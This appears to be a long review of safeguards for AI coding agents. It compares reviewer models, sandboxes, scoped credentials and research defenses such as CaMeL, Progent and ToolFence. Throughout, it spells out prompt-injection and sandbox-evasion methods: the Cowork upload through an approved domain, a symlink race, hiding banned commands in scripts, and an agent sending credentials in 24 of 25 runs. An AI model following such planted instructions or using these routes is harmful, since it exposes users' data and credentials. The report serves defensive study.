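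Using a more capable OpenAI model as the reviewer didn't solve this problem. When Yang and colleagues tried it on Codex's requests, the number of misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Stating the limits helped the reviewers far more, and it also helped the acting agents. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. Clear instructions were therefore a very good safeguard in this benchmark, which involved no attacker.

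Some errors remained even when the reviewer knew the limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it recognized the user probably hadn't authorized, usually because the effects looked small or reversible.

Least privilege and a good prompt require a company to specify the same limits. "Only Alex's files, only in the development environment" could be a sentence in the prompt or the scope of a key. If the storage system can issue such a key, it will reject every deletion outside that scope, whereas the reviewers still approved 8–26% of them. Many companies avoid writing these limits down, and a reviewer model makes that work easier to put off, but the model makes worse decisions without them.

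### Harm that the command doesn't show

Even a reviewer that knows the limits may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same cleanup command deletes temporary files in one project but source code and version history in another, because each project defines the command differently.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks around this problem. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These runs used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a GLM model as the agent, so they don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Any reviewer that judges a command mainly by its text would have similar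 trouble.

Wu, Chen and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs a command in a container with the network off, then reviews it afterward. The reviewer gets a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the addresses it tried to contact. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. When they replaced the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, keeping the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set.

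The reviewer was better informed because containment let it run commands to see what they did. Without the sandbox and the ability to undo changes, running a dangerous command this way would be no safer than approving it. The method can't reverse a deletion in a cloud account, and a malicious tool might detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there. Neither benchmark included such a tool.

### Prompt injection

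In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an independent company, tested how well Claude Code and Codex resisted prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. Each of the 72 scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, contained a planted instruction that would have led to harm such as data theft or financial fraud if the agent had followed it. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts.

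| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude Code results cover three models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and the bypass figure is an average. Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of Claude Code's result. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded in bypass mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. No attacks succeeded in auto mode, which is good for users but only weak evidence that the reviewer is effective.

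In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than with Full Access. But Full Access removes the sandbox too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. The sandbox probably did little against attacks in the browser, though, because Trajectory Labs connected the browser to both agents through MCP, and Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools connected that way. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

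Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the test. Real attackers can adapt. Anthropic reports that on another company's injection benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adjust each one.

Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He preferred to find a practical way to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of an agent's reach.

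Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack outside that test set. Rehberger said the attack beat auto mode in most runs, and he recommended sandboxes and restricted network access for unattended agents.

### When the user passes on the attacker's instruction

Auto mode and Auto-review both judge an action partly by whether the user wanted it, but an attacker can deceive the user instead of the agent. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send private credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

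In an ordinary prompt injection, the planted instruction conflicts with the user's request, and a model can detect the conflict. Here, the theft was part of the user's own request. Nothing in the conversation showed that someone had deceived the employee, so a safeguard that compares actions with the user's wishes had no conflict to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

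If a network limit lets the agent's commands reach only a few approved addresses, the transfer fails no matter who asked for it. A file limit can stop the theft earlier by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Either limit would also work if the user were careless or the model misbehaved without being told to.

The exercise took place before auto mode's release, so 24 out of 25 isn't a miss rate for auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic has since told the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even when the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule would help against this kind of deception because approval no longer depends on the user's wishes, but the reviewer still has to detect that a command sends secrets out.

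Network limits can fail too, if an approved address accepts data from anyone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, has to reach Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The network filter let the data through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a narrower limit, which also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials.

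### The missing comparison with containment

Anthropic's experiment compared a reviewer model with people who approved nearly everything. Anthropic's injection tests compared auto mode with bypass mode, and OpenAI measured how many synthetic dangers its reviewer caught. None of these tests had the same agent do the same tasks once with a reviewer and once with a tight sandbox or a narrowly scoped key.

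Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran six coding harnesses with the same model and planted misleading instructions in the agents' working materials. For each safeguard, they measured how many of the attacker's aims succeeded and how much legitimate work the agents completed.

In two of the tasks, the harness either approved everything automatically or sent permission requests to a reviewer model. The reviewer cut the attacks' success rate from 95.6% to 29.2%, but the share of legitimate work completed fell from 95.4% to 77.1%. In two other tasks, Zhu and colleagues turned network isolation on and off. Isolation cut the attacks' success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, and the share of legitimate work completed fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely in steps that needed the network.

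The two safeguards were tested on different tasks, so these results don't show that isolation is better. The attacks in the isolation tasks depended on the network, so turning it off was bound to stop nearly all of them. The reviewer tasks included attacks that deleted recovery snapshots, which an agent may be able to do without a network. Both safeguards also blocked a good deal of legitimate work, in similar amounts.

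The tests are good reason to replace constant approval prompts with a reviewer model, but not to run agents without a sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of defense "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

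## What engineers report about building containment

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code already had a sandbox that made most approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic added a reviewer model partly because the sandbox has to be configured for each new capability, and giving the agent access to the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation.

In May 2026, Anthropic advised other builders to design containment first and steer the model's behavior second. OpenAI calls alignment training the foundation of its approach, yet it ships Codex with the sandbox on. Companies' stated priorities therefore explain little about the defaults on people's laptops, and practical difficulties may explain more. Builders' own accounts are the best evidence of those difficulties, though companies have a reason to present defaults they chose as technical necessities.

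### Rules about the text of a command

The easiest way to limit an agent is to list the commands it may or may not run, but a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. An agent that can't use the usual delete command can overwrite a file with an empty one. Zed notes that an agent can get around a ban on a git command by hiding it in a script, starting a second shell to run it, or storing it in a variable first.

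Build commands are harder to restrict because the agent can usually edit the file that defines what "make test" does. Allowing the command therefore lets the agent run nearly anything, but blocking it stops the agent from testing its own work.

Text matching also causes trouble when a builder applies it cautiously. Claude Code lets users name commands that should run outside the sandbox, because some tools don't work inside it. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project that runs Claude Code under strict settings, reports measurements for gh, GitHub's command-line tool. A plain gh command ran outside the sandbox as intended, but the same command ran inside if it saved its output to a file, passed it to another program, or contained a backtick anywhere. Backticks can make a shell run a second command, so Anthropic has good reason to be careful, but in a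 description of a code change they are usually just formatting.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

When a command in an operating-system sandbox, or any program it starts, tries to open a file or make a connection, the operating system checks the attempt against the sandbox's rules. The check doesn't depend on the command's wording, so a ban on writing outside the project applies equally to a delete command and a Python script.

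The drawback is that ordinary development tools rely on access that a sandbox removes. Apache Magpie's catalog of failures includes these:

- Some tests start a small web server on the developer's machine and then connect to it. The sandbox may refuse to let the server start, or treat the machine's own address as a forbidden website.
- Many programmers sign their changes with a key that a separate program holds. The sandbox blocks the connection to that program.
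- On a Mac, gh relies on a system service to check websites' certificates. The sandbox hides the service, so gh can't verify that it has reached GitHub.
- Package managers keep their downloads in the home folder, which a strict sandbox hides.

Databases cause a similar problem. Claude Code sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. Anthropic explains that most database clients ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an address the user has allowed.

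The error messages often don't mention the sandbox. A blocked test server can produce "Address already in use", and a blocked connection to the signing program can look like a missing key. A developer, or the agent, may then look for a bug that doesn't exist. Magpie's developers wrote a diagnostic tool and a script that prints a hint after each known error. They say their catalog of failures "grows by experience, not by prediction", which fits Anthropic's complaint that each new capability needs configuring. Some of the failures come from Magpie's own settings, which are stricter than Claude Code's. The catalog also can't show how often developers run into each failure.

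Most of the fixes take a few lines in a settings file, but Docker needs much more. Docker runs programs in containers through a background service with very broad rights. Any program that can send requests to this service can use it to open almost any of the user's files, so connecting a sandboxed agent to Docker largely cancels the sandbox. Magpie's developers wrote a gateway that runs outside the sandbox and checks each Docker request. It blocks certain requests, such as those that would expose folders the user hasn't allowed. But it can't inspect the traffic of Docker's newer build system, so it blocks those builds altogether. This rules out some projects' standard tools, including the one developers use to run tests for Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs. Magpie's developers recommend that the agent stop and let the user run such tools.

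A sandbox also has to withstand deliberate attempts to confuse it. Zed describes an attack that uses a symlink, a file that redirects programs to another location:

1. The agent asks for permission to write to a subfolder of the project, and the user agrees because this looks harmless.
2. Just before the sandbox starts, a second process replaces the subfolder with a link to the user's home folder.
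3. A careless sandbox follows the link and opens the home folder for writing.
4. The agent adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer.

The swap has to happen within a gap that usually lasts a few hundred microseconds. An engineer building an ordinary feature could reasonably ignore such an unlikely coincidence, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command.

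Closing a security gap can break normal operations. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing certain project files that other programs run automatically, such as shell startup files and git hooks. Otherwise, an agent could plant a script there for the developer to trigger later. But switching to another version of the project fails if git needs to replace one of these protected files.

### macOS, Linux and Windows

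How much work a sandbox takes depends heavily on the operating system.

| System | What the sandbox uses | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt, which is built in | Nothing |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, which gives a command its own restricted view of the computer | Install it if it's missing; recent versions of Ubuntu may also need an extra security profile |
| Windows, with Codex | Separate user accounts, restricted permissions and firewall rules | Approve a setup step that needs administrator rights |
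| Windows, with Claude Code or Zed | Bubblewrap inside WSL, a Linux layer | Install WSL and work inside it |

The controls also differ by operating system. On a Mac, a Claude Code user can allow a connection only to the program that holds the signing key. On Linux, according to Apache Magpie, the only setting allows every connection of that type, including any to Docker. System updates can also disrupt a working sandbox. In January 2026, a user on Cursor's forum reported that a browser-testing tool had stopped working inside the sandbox on a new version of macOS.

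Some developers run the agent in a container and expect the agent's own sandbox to work there. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that containers may lack the features the sandbox needs, and that the sandbox may then shut off without notifying the user.

Windows has been the hardest system to support. When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why none of three existing Windows features would do:

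- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the agent chooses.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's actual tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include the feature.
- Integrity levels stop programs marked as less trusted from changing files marked as more trusted. To let Codex edit a project this way, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as less trusted, which would have exposed it to every other less trusted program on the computer.

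Chrome's sandbox already worked on Windows in 2008, but a web page needs far less access than a developer's tools do.

Wiesen's first version did not need administrator rights. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave that identity permission to write only to the project and any other folders the user had listed. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user and the artificial identity had permission. This worked well for files, but Wiesen had no equally firm way to block the network. Codex changed settings so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address, and it placed fake versions of some network programs so that they would run instead of the real ones. Any program that opened its own connection could bypass both measures. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and judged it too weak, because even well-meant programs would get around it by accident.

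The Windows firewall could block traffic properly, but it can't apply a rule to that kind of artificial identity. A rule against Python would have blocked Python for the developer as well as the agent. Wiesen therefore created two extra user accounts to run the agent's commands, and the firewall cuts one of them off from the network. The new accounts couldn't read the developer's files, so the setup program has to grant them access to common folders. Codex also couldn't start a restricted command directly under another account, so Wiesen added a helper program to do it. OpenAI keeps the first version as a weaker fallback.

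A builder can overcome the lack of a suitable Windows sandbox, but only with a lot of specialist work. Claude Code still runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user installs the Linux layer. The lack of a Windows sandbox can't explain why Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default on Macs, where Seatbelt is built in and Codex and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default.

### Files that left through an approved domain

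Blocking the network entirely gets in the way of so much work that many agents come with a list of approved domains instead. The leak from Claude Cowork shows how much such a list can permit. The attack used api.anthropic.com, an address that Cowork's network filter had to allow. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. A malicious file ends up in the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
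2. The agent follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. The agent uploads those files to Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key.
4. The filter sees an approved address and lets the upload through, so the files arrive in the attacker's account.

Cowork's sandbox worked as its designers intended, but it still let the agent upload files to any Anthropic account. The sandbox had a list of domains the agent could contact, including one that Cowork needed to reach Claude, and that domain also accepted file uploads. The designers had thought of the list as a set of places the agent could safely contact. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the domain offers.

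Anthropic added a second filter inside the virtual machine that checks each request to Anthropic's servers. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. The filter has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

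This fix would be harder to apply to other companies' domains. Anthropic runs both the agent and the service, so it knows that Cowork should use exactly one credential, but a developer may have good reasons to use several GitHub accounts and dozens of repositories. The fix also requires a filter that reads the contents of encrypted requests, whereas Claude Code's network filter by default checks only the name of the destination. Anthropic has warned that even that check can fail through domain fronting, in which a connection names an approved domain but reaches a different site behind the same provider.

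A builder can instead limit how long an approval lasts. When a user combines auto mode with the sandbox, the agent lists the hosts each command needs, and the reviewer model judges the list and the command together. The command can reach those hosts only while it runs. This is closer to least privilege than a permanent list of allowed hosts, but a model still decides which hosts to include, and access to a host still includes all its functions.

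### Virtual machines and what moved out of them

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings. No program outside the virtual machine could allow a command to run outside it. Claude Code does have a program outside its sandbox that can run commands unsandboxed, so a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction may lead to an exception.

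Anthropic first ran both Cowork's main agent loop and the agent's commands inside a virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the main loop out and kept only the commands inside. The company says this made little difference to security, which is plausible because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the commands can reach.

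Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connectors that link an agent to other programs on the same computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine broke them. Some could not work there at all because they had to communicate with a database or another program on the user's desktop. Local connectors now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. This seems a larger concession than moving the agent's loop, because a connector outside the virtual machine can act on the rest of the computer.

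Corporate customers also objected that isolating the agent made attacks harder to detect. Many companies install software that watches each computer for signs of an attack, and it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterward but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Users can still choose how much of their data to expose. Cowork can open a folder with read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. The last option suits someone who wants the agent to reorganize documents but is afraid of losing them, though an agent that can write to a file may still be able to ruin its contents.

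Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used components such as virtual machines held up, while the parts it had built around them failed. The leak went through a filter Anthropic had built. Claude Code had a similar weakness at startup. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a shared project, and Claude Code ran a command from that file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Turning on the sandbox wouldn't have helped, because commands of this type run outside it.

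That finding is a reason to be wary of the workarounds that make containment usable, because Magpie's Docker gateway, Wiesen's helper program and Anthropic's network filters are all new code that attackers have had less time to test.

### One GitHub task and the keys that fit it

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on a computer, but the keys the agent can use determine what it can do to a GitHub account or a cloud database. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, named values that every command they start can read. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent with a shell and left secrets in these variables, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Goel designed the test to bring out this problem, so the result shows that it happens easily but not how common it is.

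An API key is a secret string that identifies a program to an online service. It often works for months, or until someone cancels it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program part of their access to a service without sharing a password. The service issues the program a token with one or more scopes, which are named bundles of permissions. The service decides what each bundle contains, so a user can't grant less than the smallest bundle.

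Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, work through the example of an agent that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. Issues are the tasks and bug reports that programmers file about a project. The agent needs two read-only tools for this. How much more it gets depends on the credential:

- A classic personal access token with the scope called "repo" gives the agent about 40 tools through GitHub's MCP server, and 16 of them can change things. The token works on every repository the user can access.
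- A fine-grained token can limit the agent to reading one chosen repository.
- A GitHub App, an integration with permissions of its own, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

For someone with 50 repositories, the classic token allows up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but the task needs only two. In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could exploit the extra access by planting instructions in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have prevented this.

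GitHub already offers that token, so a lack of narrow permissions isn't always the obstacle. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Someone who wants least privilege has to either create a new token for each task or combine the permissions for every task the agent might get. Combining them is much easier, but it results in a broad token again.

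Other services use broad categories too. Amazon's cloud service classifies each action as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions, so reading confidential data falls into the same category as reading harmless data.

Excess permissions were common long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures from older studies of other systems. The first is that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used only 1% of their cloud permissions. That figure comes from a Microsoft report, which Joy Chik of Microsoft cited in a March 2023 post announcing new identity-security features. Microsoft had a product to promote, and an unused permission may still be needed in an emergency.

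In a 2022 USENIX Security paper, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Workflows are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. A share this close to 100% suggests that most had kept a default setting. Unlike an agent, a workflow runs the same steps each time, so narrowing its permissions should have been fairly easy. Developers rarely did so, which means that agents' changing needs can't be the whole explanation for why agents have broad permissions.

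### Connectors that hold the keys

Users often give a key to an MCP server rather than directly to the agent. The server offers the agent a set of tools and uses the key whenever the agent calls one. If the agent never sees the key, it can't leak it, but it can still use whatever access the tools provide. Surapani and colleagues point out that one party may request the task, another choose the action, a third hold the credential and a fourth receive the request, so a valid token doesn't show that the user wanted the action.

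A connector's risks also depend on where it runs. A local connector may have the user's full access to the computer, as in Claude Code, where connectors run outside the sandbox, but the user can inspect its code and stay on one version. The company behind a remote connector can change how it behaves after the user has approved it, so Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar ones on fake data first.

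Claude Code can hide a key from the agent's commands without any help from the service that accepts the key. The commands get a placeholder, which would be useless to a thief, and the sandbox's proxy replaces it with the real key on requests to approved hosts. But the feature is hard to apply everywhere. Amazon's cloud service requires a signature calculated from both the key and the request, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature, which it can't do for some uploads. On Macs, Claude Code can't replace keys inside files with placeholders, so it blocks the whole file, which stops tools that need it. Hiding a key also doesn't limit what it can do, so a command that uses the placeholder can still delete a database if the real key can.

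A better arrangement would be a token that fits one task and expires soon afterward. Much of the work would fall on each service the agent uses. Parkinson and colleagues' design implies that the service, or a program in front of it, would have to:

- issue tokens automatically, for a single resource and a single kind of operation
- make each token expire when the task no longer needs it
- check during use whether someone has canceled a token early
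- reject any request outside the token's limits, whatever the agent or connector asks for

GitHub's tokens expire after one hour, which limits how long an agent keeps its access. To end access sooner, GitHub would have to check for cancellations as requests arrive, or the deployer would have to put a proxy in front of GitHub. Some delay would remain, because programs keep copies of tokens and requests already under way still finish. Expiry also does little to prevent theft, since an agent can leak a file within seconds of getting access to it.

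Narrow tokens achieve little if a connector keeps an old, broad one. Parkinson and colleagues' design requires every route by which the agent can act to go through the system that issues the tokens, and they consider this its most demanding condition. The number of tools makes it difficult to meet. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found more than 177,000 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

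An agent can also end up with more access than it was directly given. Goel gives the example of a tightly sandboxed agent that is allowed to start an automated workflow. The workflow may have credentials for the company's live systems, so permission to start it can amount to permission to do whatever it does. Goel recommends scoped tokens but lists their drawbacks, including the infrastructure needed to manage them and tasks that fail when a scope is too narrow.

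### Barriers that better interfaces could remove

Several of these problems come from how today's software works and have little to do with AI. Other companies could fix many of them:

| Barrier | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Windows has no sandbox suited to development tools | Microsoft, or each builder separately at greater cost |
| Database clients ignore the sandbox's proxy | The makers of the clients |
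| Access to Docker gives access to most of the computer | Docker, with a more limited way to make requests |
| An approved domain offers unwanted functions | The service, by putting risky functions on separate domains |
| A scope covers more than the task | The service, with smaller scopes |
| A user has to create a new token for each task | The service and the builder, with a way to issue tokens automatically |

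Open-ended tasks create other barriers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing a GitLab issue when it finds that the issue depends on another one. A helpful agent should read both to write a better summary. But nobody could have listed the second issue when the task began, and the agent learned about it from text that an attacker could have written. When the user moves on to a new task, the harness can erase the agent's memory and work out its permissions again, which is safe but loses useful context. If the harness keeps the memory, text from an attacker may influence what the agent asks for next.

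Some legitimate tasks need a dangerous combination of permissions. To move part of a private program into a public project, an agent has to read private code, publish code, and perhaps read comments from strangers. An attacker needs the same abilities to steal the code. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid the combination and have the owner approve exceptions, which brings a human decision back into the process.

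An agent's output can also cause harm after the agent has finished, as with the build script in Zed's example. No interface can remove this risk without making the code less useful, though the developer could test the code in a sandbox first.

Many agents' tasks are much less open-ended than these examples. A company that has an agent summarize the same repository's issues every morning could give it a read-only token once and not change its permissions again. The fixes in the table would help most with such routine work, but builders can make few of them on their own. Anthropic could close the Cowork leak by itself because it ran the agent, the filter and the service that received the files.

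## Benchmark tests of narrower permissions and undo

Even if every online service offered fine-grained permissions, someone would still have to choose the right ones for each task. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that make this choice automatically and others that can undo an agent's changes. Most are prototypes, but tests give a rough idea of what builders would gain and lose by adopting them.

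### What the tests measure

Five measures matter to a builder:

- how many ordinary tasks the agent completes
- how many attacks succeed
- how many legitimate actions the safeguard refuses
- how often the user has to answer a question
- how much time and computing the safeguard adds

Few studies report all five measures, though none of them means much alone. For example, a safeguard that refused every action would stop every attack, and one that asked the user about every action would never have to refuse one itself.

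Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, Slack, banking and travel-booking tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in the text that the tools return.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a colleague a summary. Going by the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

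1. A planner model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner never sees the results.
3. To summarize the notes, the program calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
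4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to an attacker, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it can't send anything or add a step to the program. Planted text could still change a value that the program uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of a recipient's address. The labels and the policy are meant to catch such changes.

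CaMeL still depends on a model to interpret the user's request, but the model does this before any untrusted text arrives. Ordinary code then holds the agent to that interpretation.

The drawback is that the planner has to write the whole program without seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can adapt to what a tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of every tool's output format because the planner couldn't otherwise write code to read it.

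Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. The agent completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without a defense. The attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, but the agent took about 13 times as long. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had little reason to optimize CaMeL's performance.

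Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also improved security less for the stronger models. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A builder using either of these stronger models would lose a substantial amount of completed work and gain almost no security on the benchmark.

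That comparison undervalues CaMeL, because the benchmark's attackers don't adapt to their target. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who do adapt had some success against every frontier model in a large test. GPT-5.5's perfect score depends on how the model responds to particular wordings, whereas under CaMeL no wording can add a step to an agent's plan once the planner has written it.

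But this protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate the other two. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator included a summary of the database results in its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. They fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. No attacks then succeeded, but the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

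### One email task under a changing policy

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week", nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to explain a system that updates the agent's permissions as it works.

| Step | What happens | What the policy allows |
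|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request | A search for that one email |
| 2 | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages, if the approver agrees |
| 3 | The agent finds the user's Slack name | Slack messages to the user only |
| 4 | The agent reads 20 emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | No change |
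| 5 | The agent tries to forward the inbox, then posts the summary | The Slack message but not the email |

After each step, a language model proposes a new policy based on what the agent has learned. A logic solver then checks whether the new policy permits anything that the old one didn't. If it only removes permissions, it takes effect at once, as in step 3; otherwise, someone has to approve it. In step 4, the model might be tricked into proposing that the agent be allowed to send email, but the solver would detect the added permission and hold the policy for approval.

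Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

The approver has to distinguish the legitimate request for Slack access from the attacker's request for email access, even though both come from text in an email. A builder can set Progent to refuse every addition, but Alice's task would then stop at step 2. If Progent accepted every addition, the attack could succeed. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the approver would see few prompts, which should reduce approval fatigue but wouldn't make each decision easier.

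The policy also limits who receives the Slack message but not its content, so a planted instruction could still make the agent leave something important out of the summary.

### Checking recipients and amounts

A permission to use a tool is often much too broad. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, and text planted by an attacker gives a different account number. The payment to the attacker uses the same tool and the same amount, so permission to use the payment tool covers it too.

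ToolFence, built by Li and colleagues, also restricts where a payment's details can come from. In this case, the recipient must come from the bill and the amount from the user's request, and the agent can pay only once. A language model writes these limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code checks each action against them.

Li and colleagues tested how much each restriction adds, using 285 unauthorized actions. Permissions that named only the tool let through 89% of them. That share fell to 81% when the permissions also restricted the source of the details, then to 41% when they restricted the stage of the task, and to 2% when they limited the number of uses. None of these restrictions blocked any of 227 legitimate actions. The sizes of the drops partly reflect the test set, because Li and colleagues had added attempts to use a permission too early or more than once.

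All five actions that got through came from a single task in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Permissions built from the user's request can't help when someone has deceived the user. Claude Code had the same problem when an employee unknowingly gave it an attacker's prompt.

Li and colleagues also compared ToolFence with other defenses on the same model, Qwen3-max. One of them, PromptArmor, is a behavioral guardrail that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from text before the agent reads it.

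| Defense | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | Successful AgentDojo attacks | Successful long-horizon attacks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% | 6.3 seconds |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% | 9.5 seconds |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% | 81.7 seconds |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% | 10.3 seconds |

On AgentDojo alone, a builder would have little reason to choose ToolFence over PromptArmor. The two differ on the long-horizon attacks from a separate benchmark, AgentLAB. These attacks spread planted text over several records so that the harmful action looks like a natural next step. PromptArmor stopped few of them. ToolFence stopped more but still let through more than a quarter, sometimes because the attack led it to grant an overly broad permission.

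ToolFence starts with an initial set of permissions, and when the agent needs something they left out, a reviewer model decides whether to add it. Li and colleagues tested the value of this on Agent Security Bench, using Llama 3.3. With fixed permissions alone, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks while under attack, compared with 40.1% with no defense. When the reviewer could add permissions, the agent completed 44.3%, and the attacks' success rate rose only from 4.8% to 5.1%.

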